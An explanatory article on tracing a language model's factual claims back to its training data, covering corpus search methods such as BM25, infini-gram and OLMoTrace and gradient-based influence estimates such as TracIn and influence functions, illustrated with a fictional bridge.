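# Checking where a language model learned a claim by tracing it to the training data

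## What a model claims when it names its source

Training-data attribution methods link a language model's output to particular documents in its training text. When the output is a factual assertion, the task is called fact tracing. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed this task and defined it as identifying which training examples taught a model to generate the assertion. A model will usually give an answer when a user asks where a fact came from, but this answer, the source statement, is generated text like any other and can be wrong even when the fact is right.

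Suppose a user asks a model when the Marrow Bridge, which is fictional, opened. The model answers 1931 and adds that it learned the date from the bridge's encyclopedia article. The training data contain that article, and it gives the year as 1931. They also contain forty other pages that repeat the date, and a list of bridges that includes the Marrow Bridge but has no dates. The model's statement about its source may well be true, but it is less obvious what would make it true.

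### Learning a date without learning where it came from

A model learns from a training corpus, a collection of documents that is usually enormous. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced facts through a corpus of 365 million passages for a model that is small by current standards. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as P(token | preceding text). Training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability.

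The loss measures how far the model is from that goal. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the model reads "The Marrow Bridge opened in" and gives "1931" (treated as one token, for simplicity) a probability of 0.02. The loss is then about 3.9. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. The loss on a whole document is the average over its tokens. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little, and training takes a small step the other way:

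θ′ = θ − η ∇L(d)

Here θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the step, η is the step size, and ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on document d. In practice each step pools many documents and rescales the gradient, but the principle is the same.

Ordinary training keeps no record of which document taught the model what. An encyclopedia article that gives a date makes a tiny change to a very large number of parameters, and the next document adds its own change on top. The final parameters are the starting values plus the sum of all these changes, and nobody can recover the individual changes from the sum. Each change also depends on the order of the documents, because training computes each gradient at the parameter values that earlier documents left. Nothing in the procedure ties the date to a title or a file name. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language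 Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) blame this standard practice for models' unreliable citations. To get a small model to cite its own training documents, they had to write an identifier into each one.

When asked for its source, a model therefore generates a probable continuation, as it does for any other question. Opening dates of bridges tend to appear in encyclopedia articles, so the model is likely to name "the encyclopedia article" whichever page it learned the date from.

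Language models often invent the sources they name. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) describes an early case in which Meta's LLaMA-2, asked for a citation, made up an article and then summarized it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, cite earlier studies that put the share of invented references at 86% and at up to 91.4%, with wrong attributions in 24–46% of the few authentic ones. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all of them invented citations, at rates between 14.23% and 94.93%. Models were also poor at checking citations. In the same tests, they correctly judged whether a citation was valid 38% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. All of these figures concern only whether a reference exists and fits. A reference that does both may still have had nothing to do with the model's training.

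Unlike training documents, sources inside a conversation are still available to the model as text. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-ceiling accuracy at telling sources apart in its simplest condition, though the pattern changed after a delay. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the model's report. They then copied in the key-value cache (the intermediate results a model keeps for words it has already processed) from a run with the same question and answer but a different document. This time, the report followed the copied cache in every run that qualified for the test. So the report depends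 on a trace left during answering, but the experiments don't show whether that trace reflects use of the document or only its availability.

Nothing of the kind exists for the Marrow Bridge article. The model was trained on it, and only the resulting changes to the parameters remain. Even a perfectly reliable report of the sort that Afendulev and colleagues study would be "own knowledge", which is correct but does not help the user.

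### Four claims in one sentence

"I learned it from the encyclopedia article" contains four claims, and they call for different tests:

1. Presence: the named document was in the training data.
2. Support: the document states the fact, or states something that entails it.
3. Influence: the document raised the probability that the model gives this answer.
4. Necessity: without the document, the model would not give the answer.

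A supporting document states or entails the fact. An influential document is one whose presence in training changed the probability that the model asserts the fact. An influential document can lower that probability, as a page that dates the bridge to 1934 would, but the source statement is true only if the document raised it. Some papers, including the one by Chang and colleagues, use "attribution" only for finding supporting documents, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

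A source can be present in the training data without supporting the claim. If the model had named the list of bridges, a search would find the list in the corpus, but the list includes the Marrow Bridge without a date. The encyclopedia article could also fail to support the claim if the corpus held an old copy from before any editor added the year.

An article can support a claim but have almost no influence on the model. Suppose that training reached the article last, when the forty other pages had already pushed the probability of "1931" to 0.99. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show why the article would then have little effect. They compare the usual loss, −log p, with −log[p/(1−p)], which measures the odds of the correct token against all the others. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one is smaller by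 a factor of 1 − p. That factor is 0.98 at a probability of 0.02 and 0.01 at 0.99, so the late article's gradient is about a hundredth of what it would have been at the start, other things being equal. This shrinking is called saturation. The article may still have raised the probability slightly, so anyone who tests for influence has to decide how large an increase counts.

If the article comes early in training and raises the probability considerably, it has influenced the model but may still not be necessary, because a model retrained without it would learn the date from the forty pages anyway. The same is true of each of those pages, so none of the 41 documents is necessary on its own. But a model trained without any of them would have little basis for favoring 1931 over 1929. A claim of necessity therefore means little unless it specifies exactly which documents are removed.

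Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, apply such a test to whole groups of documents. They train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the documents that carry the fact. They count the fact as learned from those documents if two conditions hold:

- log p_full(correct) > log p_full(wrong), for every wrong alternative on a list;
- log p_filtered(correct) ≤ log p_filtered(wrong), for at least one of them.

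For the bridge, the full model would have to rate 1931 above every other year on the list, and the filtered model would have to rate at least one other year as high as 1931 or higher.

Even removing a group of training examples can fail to remove a fact. For *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers deleted from a Persian corpus the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact. The model still got many of the facts right in Persian. It either learned them from English text or inferred them from the remaining Persian sentences, so the deleted sentences were not necessary for those facts.

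A document can be influential without supporting anything, so the four claims are not strictly ordered. One fact that Chang and colleagues traced was the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. Their model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the passage their method ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. The passage may have strengthened a link between the name and Ethiopia, or it may have done nothing, since the ranking is an estimate. The list of bridges could have worked in a similar way if most of the other bridges on it opened around 1930.

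Defining necessity also requires a threshold for "would not give the answer". Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model that generates an assertion with a probability of 10% knows it, and leave the question open. Removing the article might lower the probability of 1931 from 0.6 to 0.4. A model that always outputs the most likely year may still answer 1931, while one that samples from the probabilities will give that answer less often.

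When a model says it learned a claim from a source, the statement can probably be true even if the model would have learned the claim without that source. Someone who read a date in a book, and afterwards saw it everywhere, can fairly say that she learned it from the book. The requirement that the source influenced the model is harder to drop, because it is difficult to see how a model could have learned a date from a page that made no difference to it.

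### What would count as ground truth

Ground truth, in this field, means a reference answer good enough to score other answers against. For a statement about a source, it would have to be independent of the model's own report, since checking the report against itself would confirm nothing. Research on other kinds of self-report also shows the need for independence. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) followed what models output about their own "minds" through successive stages of training and found that the reports vary with the phrasing of the question, including after the final stages. The study did not examine statements about sources.

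The reference also needs a known error rate, which most candidates lack. A search of the corpus can establish whether the document is there and often whether it supports the claim, but not whether it influenced the model. An estimate of influence is independent of the model's statement about its source, but on a real corpus there is normally no way to tell how accurate the estimate is. Retraining without the document tests influence more directly, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that doing this for every document is infeasible for large models and that the outcome is sensitive to randomness in training.

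Researchers come closest to knowing where a model learned a fact when they plant it. They invent the fact, write the documents containing it, and train a model on them, so that no other document can have taught it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) did this with 3,537 fabricated Wikipedia-style articles. If a researcher had made up the Marrow Bridge and written the article and the forty pages herself, she would know that the date came from those 41 documents, but not how much each contributed. A model can also learn a fact indirectly. Akyürek and colleagues note that a model can infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu, so they also planted facts with no connection to anything else in the data. A method's accuracy on planted facts doesn't establish how accurate it will be on the next real question.

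### Scoring a ranked list

Attribution methods mostly return a ranking of training documents, and two measures for judging such rankings recur throughout the literature. Recall@k looks at the top k places. Unfortunately it has more than one meaning. Chang and colleagues report the share of facts for which at least one supporting document appears in the top ten. Yu and colleagues report the share of a fact's known sources that the method finds, and they set k equal to the number N of those sources. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, takes the rank of the first correct document for each query, divides 1 by it, and averages the results:

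MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank(q)

where |Q| is the number of queries and rank(q) is the rank of the first correct document for query q.

Suppose a researcher has planted two facts in two documents each and a third fact in a single document, and a method ranks the sources as follows.

| Query | Ranks of the known sources | Any source in top 5? | Share of sources in top 5 | Share of sources in top N | 1 / first rank |
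|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 1 and 4 | yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| Fact B | 2 and 9 | yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Fact C | 20 | no | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The same rankings thus have a recall of 0.67, 0.50 or 0.33, depending on the definition. Recall and MRR can differ much more than this. In one experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, a method had a perfect MRR but a Recall@10 of about 8%, because each fact had dozens of sources and the top ten results can include at most ten of them.

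Both measures have a gap for the user with the bridge. A method that ranks one of the forty pages first earns a full reciprocal rank of 1, even if the encyclopedia article, the only document the source statement names, comes fortieth. The documents counted as correct are also usually those that support the claim, and Chang and colleagues warn that these may not be the ones that influenced the model most. They measure influence separately, by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the answer changes.

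## Searching the training corpus for the named source

The claims of presence and support concern only the training text, so anyone who has the corpus can check them without the model's parameters, although many developers keep their corpora closed. For the Marrow Bridge, this takes two searches. The first is for the encyclopedia article, to see whether it was in the corpus and what that copy stated. The second is for any supporting document, whether or not the model named it. The second search is worth running even if the first succeeds, because a user who stops at the article would miss the forty other pages.

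### Ranking documents by shared words

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It exists in several versions. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, uses the one from the search library Lucene by default:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) × TF(q, D) / [TF(q, D) + k₁(1 − b + b|D|/L)]

The sum runs over the words q in the query Q. TF(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in document D, |D| is the number of words in D, and L is the average length of a document in the corpus. Long documents are more likely to contain a query word by chance, and b sets how much the formula corrects for this, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). k₁ controls how much repeated occurrences of a word add to the score. At k₁ = 0 a word counts the same however often it occurs, while at a very large k₁ its contribution grows almost in proportion to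 the count. The textbook section *Okapi BM25* (Cambridge University Press, 2008) gives 1.2 to 2 as reasonable values for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity:

IDF(q) = ln[(N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1]

Here N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain q. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in 200 documents has an IDF of about 8.5, and one that occurs in 10,000 has an IDF of about 4.6.

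Suppose that the whole corpus consists of three documents:

- The article: "The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931."
- A web page: "Traffic first crossed the new Marrow span in 1931."
- The list: "Alder Bridge, Marrow Bridge, Tarn Bridge and Wick Bridge."

The query is "Marrow Bridge opened 1931", with k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75. The documents have 6, 9 and 9 words, so the average is 8. For the article, the expression with k₁ is 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 6/8) = 1.22. Each query word occurs once in the article, so it contributes 1/(1 + 1.22) = 0.45 of its IDF. For the two longer documents, the expression is 1.64, and a word that occurs once contributes 0.38 of its IDF. "Bridge" occurs four times in the list and contributes 4/(4 + 1.64) = 0.71 of its IDF, less than twice what it would contribute if it occurred once.

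| Query word | IDF | Article | Web page | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Bridge | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.333 |
| opened | 0.981 | 0.442 | 0 | 0 |
| 1931 | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0.178 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.926 | 0.229 | 0.384 |

The article correctly ranks first. But the list ranks above the web page, even though the page states the date and the list doesn't. The list is a distractor, a document that resembles the query without supporting the fact.

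Without the "+ 1" in the IDF, which an older version leaves out, any word that occurs in more than half of the documents gets a negative weight. In this tiny corpus that would apply to "Marrow", "Bridge" and "1931", and the article would rank last because it contains all three. In a real corpus only words like "the" are that common, and *Okapi BM25* suggests setting negative weights to zero.

The web page ranks poorly because it has "first crossed" where the query has "opened". Many search programs reduce words to their stems, so that "opening" matches "opened", but stemming doesn't match "crossed" with "opened". In Lù's tests on a collection of search benchmarks, stemming raised the average ranking score only from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100.

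In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how much rewording a query worsens search results. They took 100 facts from Akyürek and colleagues' dataset, which labels the documents that support each fact, and searched a corpus of 10,000 short texts for each one. They then reworded every query with an automatic paraphraser and searched again. Precision below is the share of results that support the fact, and recall is the share of the fact's supporting documents that the search returned.

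| Results counted | Precision, original | Precision, reworded | Recall, original | Recall, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Recall in the top row is very low either way because one result can cover only one of the documents supporting a fact, and there are usually many. In the other rows, paraphrasing lowers recall considerably even though the fact stays the same, assuming the paraphrases are accurate. Someone checking the bridge's date should therefore search with several wordings of the claim, not only the model's own sentence.

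### Comparing meanings

Embedding search tries to get around the problem of wording. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software computes the embeddings of all the documents once and then looks for those closest to the query's embedding. With a suitable network, "Traffic first crossed the new Marrow span in 1931" should be close to "The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931". A Persian page about the bridge could also be close if the network's training covered both English and Persian.

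A page that dates the bridge to 1934 would probably end up nearly as close. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) say in *SoftMatcha 2* that such a search captures coarse topic similarity. The matches were even looser in an example from Chen and colleagues, where the query was that Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in Maryland, and the top three results concerned the mayor of Moscow, an embassy in Nicosia and the town council of Edmonton. All three involve public offices and places, but none concerns Maryland. Similar texts also receive similar scores, as Chen and colleagues point out, so they appear together in the results, and if the first group is wrong, every top result is wrong.

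Embedding search might have done much better with a network built for search. Chen and colleagues instead took the embeddings from inside a language model that they had fine-tuned to fill in missing words.

### Finding identical text

Exact matching is the natural way to look for the encyclopedia article itself, because the user can copy a sentence from it and search for that string. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) sorts the corpus in advance.

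A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Liu, Min and colleagues illustrate it with the string "aabaca". If the first letter has position 0, the sorted suffixes and their positions are:

a (5), aabaca (0), abaca (1), aca (3), baca (2), ca (4)

The suffix array is therefore 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Every occurrence of a string is the beginning of some suffix, and suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in the list. The letter "a" begins the first four entries, so it occurs four times, at positions 5, 0, 1 and 3. The software only has to find the first and last matching entries, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

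Infini-gram indexes tokens rather than letters. The index needs 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. Indexing a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine and 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a string's occurrences then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever the string's length. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed four public corpora this way, totaling 5 trillion tokens.

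In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text. They kept only some of the entries in the suffix array, compressed the text, and reconstructed data as needed for each search. This let them index 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, but made searches slower. Counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, while counting one of about 1,000 characters took up to 25 seconds.

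Xu and colleagues used the index to check whether test questions for language models had leaked onto the web. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and calculated the share that occur in the corpus. They called a question clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. The same calculation would work for the encyclopedia article. If the article yields 200 such strings and 190 of them occur in the corpus, the corpus very likely contains the article or a copy of it. The user still has to open the matching documents, because the strings could be scattered over many pages that quote the article.

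Exact matching is even stricter than BM25 when you search for the fact itself. A search for "Marrow Bridge opened in 1931" misses "Marrow Bridge was opened in 1931". Yoneda and colleagues' program loosens exact matching by also finding phrases with words replaced, inserted or deleted. For a query like "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics" and discards those that never occur in the corpus. It then extends the remaining ones with words similar to "gold", discards again, and does the same for "medal". Discarding at each step keeps the number of combinations manageable. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

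This flexibility can make the search less accurate about facts. In one example from Yoneda and colleagues, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of 0.62, though they mean different things. A loose search for 1931 may well return pages with 1934 for the same reason. The program also matches words only in the order given, so it would probably miss a sentence that begins with the date.

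### Tracing a whole answer with OLMoTrace

With these tools, the user must choose which string to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for the open OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. It takes a model's complete response and looks for passages in it that occur word for word in the training data. The search covers all stages of training, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct amounts to 3.16 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

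OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the response that occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word. To do this quickly, the system takes the text from each position in the response to the end and looks it up in an infini-gram index. The corpus almost never contains that whole string, but the lookup finds where it would fall in the index's sorted list. One of the two entries next to that place must begin with the longest match, so one lookup per position is enough.

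Most of the matches are common phrases. The system therefore multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. It keeps as many stretches as 5% of the number of tokens in the response, rounded up. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more, and merges overlapping results. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the response as the query. In a test on 98 conversations with an average response of 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

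OLMoTrace keeps 23 stretches from a response of 458 tokens but only one from a response of 20 tokens, which may not be the one with the date. If the article and all forty other pages contain the same matching sentence, OLMoTrace retrieves ten of the 41 documents, so the article has about a 24% chance of being among them. Not seeing the article in the display is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the corpus. A direct infini-gram search for the sentence would count all 41 documents.

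Liu, Blanton and colleagues also had the results rated for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. For an early version, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. The language model GPT-4o gave 1.73 and 1.28, and its ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.73. Only GPT-4o rated the final version, which averaged 1.82 and 1.50, with 63.3% of first documents and 55.1% of the top five rated 2 or 3. The developers had used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the system, so the final version's figures may be somewhat inflated. The ratings also measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a page that dates the Marrow Bridge to 1934 could earn a 3.

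The developers suggest using OLMoTrace to help check facts, since users can open a matching document and judge it. But they warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response, or even as supporting evidence or citations for it. A match shows that certain words occur in the training data, but the same words can mean something else in context. For example, the words "the Marrow Bridge opened in 1931" also occur in "It is a myth that the Marrow Bridge opened in 1931".

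### Deciding whether a passage states the fact

None of these searches can show by itself that a document supports a claim, so a person or a program has to read the results. One query in Chen and colleagues' tests was the claim that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million unique visitors a month. BM25's first result gave 221 million, which supports the claim. The second gave 95 million, which contradicts it, and the third concerned 26 million copies of an entertainment franchise.

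When a search returns too many passages for a person to read, an entailment model can classify each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, uses these same three labels. Its passages often come in pairs that differ in one detail, with one supporting the claim and the other refuting it, so it is a hard test for any method that relies on how closely a passage resembles the claim.

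A general language model can do the same job if the prompt explains it, as in FASTTRACK, the system that Chen and colleagues built. Before any query, the system groups the documents by their embeddings and keeps splitting the groups until none has more than about 100 members. GPT-4 then gives each group keywords. When a query comes in, the system selects the groups whose keywords roughly match it and passes their documents to GPT-4 in batches of 15. GPT-4 writes a short analysis and scores each document 1 if it supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt includes a worked example in which the claim is that a film had earned less than $43.6 million by 22 April 2020. A document that puts the earnings below $42.6 million on that date supports the claim, but one that gives the same figure for 12 April does not, because the film could have earned more in the following ten days.

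On the 100 facts from the paraphrasing test, FASTTRACK had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.69, while BM25 had 0.49 and 0.52 at its best cutoff. On VitaminC, again with 10,000 documents, FASTTRACK reached 0.88 and 0.98, against 0.59 and 0.53 for BM25. Adding 90,000 irrelevant documents lowered FASTTRACK's figures to 0.85 and 0.92. Chen and colleagues also report that rewording the queries did not affect FASTTRACK's performance. Checking whether documents support the claim clearly helps, but OLMoTrace covers 3.16 billion documents, and the larger collection here has only 100,000. At OLMoTrace's scale, GPT-4 could read only a tiny fraction of the corpus, so the result would depend even more on the search that selects what it reads.

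More than half of FASTTRACK's missing recall came from that keyword search, which ran before GPT-4 read anything. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfect reader in GPT-4's place would have achieved a recall of only 0.83 on the 100 facts, because the keywords failed to select some groups that contained supporting documents.

GPT-4 also made mistakes. It rejected texts about the Premier of Taiwan as support for a claim about the President of the Executive Yuan, which is the same office. It also accepted a report of 182 COVID-19 cases in Kerala on 28 March as support for the claim that there had been more than 20 by 14 March. A person should therefore read at least the passages the verdict depends on, which for the bridge means the encyclopedia article.

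### What a hit or a miss establishes

If the search finds the article and the copy in the corpus gives the year as 1931, the claims of presence and support are true. The model could have learned the date there, but this doesn't show that it did. If the copy doesn't give the year, the source statement is wrong about that document, even if the date is correct. If the search finds only the other pages, the date was available in training, but either the model named the wrong source or the search missed the article.

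A fact may have been in the training data even if no search finds a document that supports it. The most obvious explanation is that the document words the fact differently, but it may also be in another language. The supporting information can also be spread over several documents. Suppose one page states that the Marrow Bridge opened in the same year as the Tarn Bridge, and another states that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1931. Together they imply that the Marrow Bridge opened in 1931, but a reader that judges each page separately will reject both.

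The index may also be incomplete. Liu, Blanton and colleagues traced a step in OLMo's solution to a competition mathematics problem to a word-for-word match in the data from the last stage of training. An index of only the first stage's web text could have missed it. The public infini-gram indexes cover particular corpora, so failing to find a source in one means little if the model was trained on other data.

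A failed search is stronger evidence that the model wasn't trained on the article than that it wasn't trained on the date, because the article has a definite text, while a bridge's opening date can be stated in countless ways. If an index of the model's complete training data contains almost none of the article's 50-character strings, the model was probably never trained on the article, except perhaps in translation or in a version with very different wording. The source statement is then very likely false, even if the bridge did open in 1931.

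## Estimating which training documents moved the model

A search can show that the encyclopedia article was in the corpus and gave the year as 1931, but it would return the same result for every model trained on that corpus, including one that never learned the date. Whether the article influenced a particular model depends on that model's parameters. Retraining the model without each document that might have mattered is infeasible, so influence methods use the existing model's gradients to estimate how leaving each document out would have changed it.

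### The effect of one training step

The query for such an estimate is the prompt and the model's answer, "The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931". The query loss is computed only on the answer, so anything that lowers this loss makes the model more likely to answer 1931.

After a small training step on a document d, θ′ = θ − η∇L(d), the query loss falls by roughly

L(q, θ) − L(q, θ′) ≈ η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

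The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. With this sign convention, a positive score means the document lowers the query loss. A page that dates the bridge to 1934 would probably get a negative score.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query gradient is (1, 2). Document A has the gradient (4, 0) and document B has (0, 1.5). The dot product with the query gradient is 1 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 4 for A and 1 × 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3 for B. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on A lowers the query loss by about 0.04 and one on B lowers it by about 0.03, so A ranks first.

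*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that adds up such effects throughout training. In the ideal version of TracIn, a researcher would record how much the query loss fell each time training used a document. Summed over all documents, these amounts would equal the total fall in the query loss over training, so they would show directly where the model learned the date. But the researcher would have to know the query before training began and train on one document at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) dismisses as far too slow.

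The practical version relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

TracIn(d, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(d, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints θᵢ, and ηᵢ is the step size at each. The formula assumes that training visited every document once between one checkpoint and the next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that an estimate from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with a step-by-step calculation than an estimate from the last checkpoint did. By the end of training the loss had flattened, so the gradients were small. Later methods, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, follow the course of training more closely.

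The formula can also score a document that was never in the training data. Garima and colleagues point out that the score then estimates the effect the document would have had if it had been included. A high score for the encyclopedia article is therefore not evidence that the model was trained on it, and the user still has to search the corpus to find out.

### The influence function

A single training step on one document does not account for the rest of the training data. Document A may change a parameter that the model uses to predict thousands of other documents, and further training on those documents would undo most of the change. The influence function, an old tool from statistics, accounts for this by estimating how the finished model would differ if training had given one document slightly more weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang,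 2017) applied it to neural networks.

Training is meant to minimize the average loss over all n documents, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(dᵢ, θ). Suppose it reaches a minimum, θ*. The gradient of R is then zero at θ*.

Now give document d a small extra weight ε. Training minimizes R(θ) + εL(d, θ) instead, and the minimum moves by some amount Δ. The gradient of the new total must be zero at the new minimum:

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(d, θ* + Δ) = 0

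If ε is tiny, Δ is tiny too. Close to the old minimum, the gradient of R grows in proportion to the distance moved, so ∇R(θ* + Δ) ≈ HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The document's own gradient also changes a little between θ* and θ* + Δ, but the formula multiplies that change by ε, which makes it small enough to ignore. This leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(d) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(d)

The parameters therefore shift against the document's gradient, as in an ordinary training step, except that H⁻¹ rescales the shift. The query loss changes by ∇L(q) · Δ. Dividing by ε and reversing the sign, so that a positive score again means a lower query loss, gives the influence function:

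I(d, q) = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(d)

Koh and Liang use the opposite sign, so their formula gives helpful documents negative scores. Removing a document is the same as setting ε to −1/n, because each document has a weight of 1/n in the average. The score divided by n therefore estimates how much the query loss would rise if the model had been trained without the document.

The Hessian is a table of second derivatives. The gradient is the steepness of the loss in each direction, and the Hessian measures the curvature, or how quickly that steepness changes. In directions where the curvature is high, even a small move raises the average loss considerably, usually because many documents depend on the parameters involved. The inverse Hessian shrinks a document's effect in those directions. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training examples.

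Suppose the curvature in the two-parameter model is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, and the two do not interact. H⁻¹ then divides the first entry of a gradient by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Document A's gradient becomes (1, 0), and its score falls from 4 to 1. Document B's gradient is still (0, 1.5) and its score is still 3, so B now ranks first. Document A might be a long table of opening dates that affects how the model completes any sentence with "opened in", and B a short page about the Marrow Bridge.

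In small models, these estimates can be accurate. Koh and Liang removed training images one at a time, retrained the model each time, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not reached a minimum, the correlation between them was 0.86.

Language models satisfy the assumptions much less well. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, and H may have no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the example, A's score becomes 4/(4 + λ) and B's becomes 3/(1 + λ).

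| Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 4 | 3 |
| Influence function, no damping | 1 | 3 |
| Damping λ = 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Damping λ = 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Damping λ = 20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Above λ = 8, document A ranks first again, because heavy damping makes the differences in curvature irrelevant. The ranking therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

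Damping also changes what the score estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that for large networks the score poorly matches the effect of retraining. It better matches the effect of a smaller adjustment to the finished model that lowers the loss on one document while keeping the parameters and other outputs close to what they were. For the Marrow Bridge, the score would estimate the effect of giving the article a little more weight now, which may differ considerably from the effect of never having trained on it.

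Garima and colleagues object to asking what would change if a document were removed, since deleting one of several near-copies is likely to have no effect. The article and the forty other pages could therefore all get low scores. TracIn avoids this problem by tracking how the loss fell during training. But its checkpoint formula ignores the order of the documents, so two identical pages get identical scores even if the model learned the date from one of them and the other appeared much later in training. Garima and colleagues see some advantage in this, since the order would be different in another training run, but it is a drawback for a user who wants to know where this model learned the date.

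### EK-FAC and the first large language models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so no one can compute or invert it. Earlier work mostly approximated the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient with a procedure that often takes thousands of steps, each of which requires at least as much computation as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to by 2023 were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

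EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a closely related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, whose curvature is never negative. It then treats the layers of the network as independent, so each has its own, much smaller matrix. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC therefore keeps one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the output gradients vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables together have 2 million entries, while the layer's full matrix would have a trillion.

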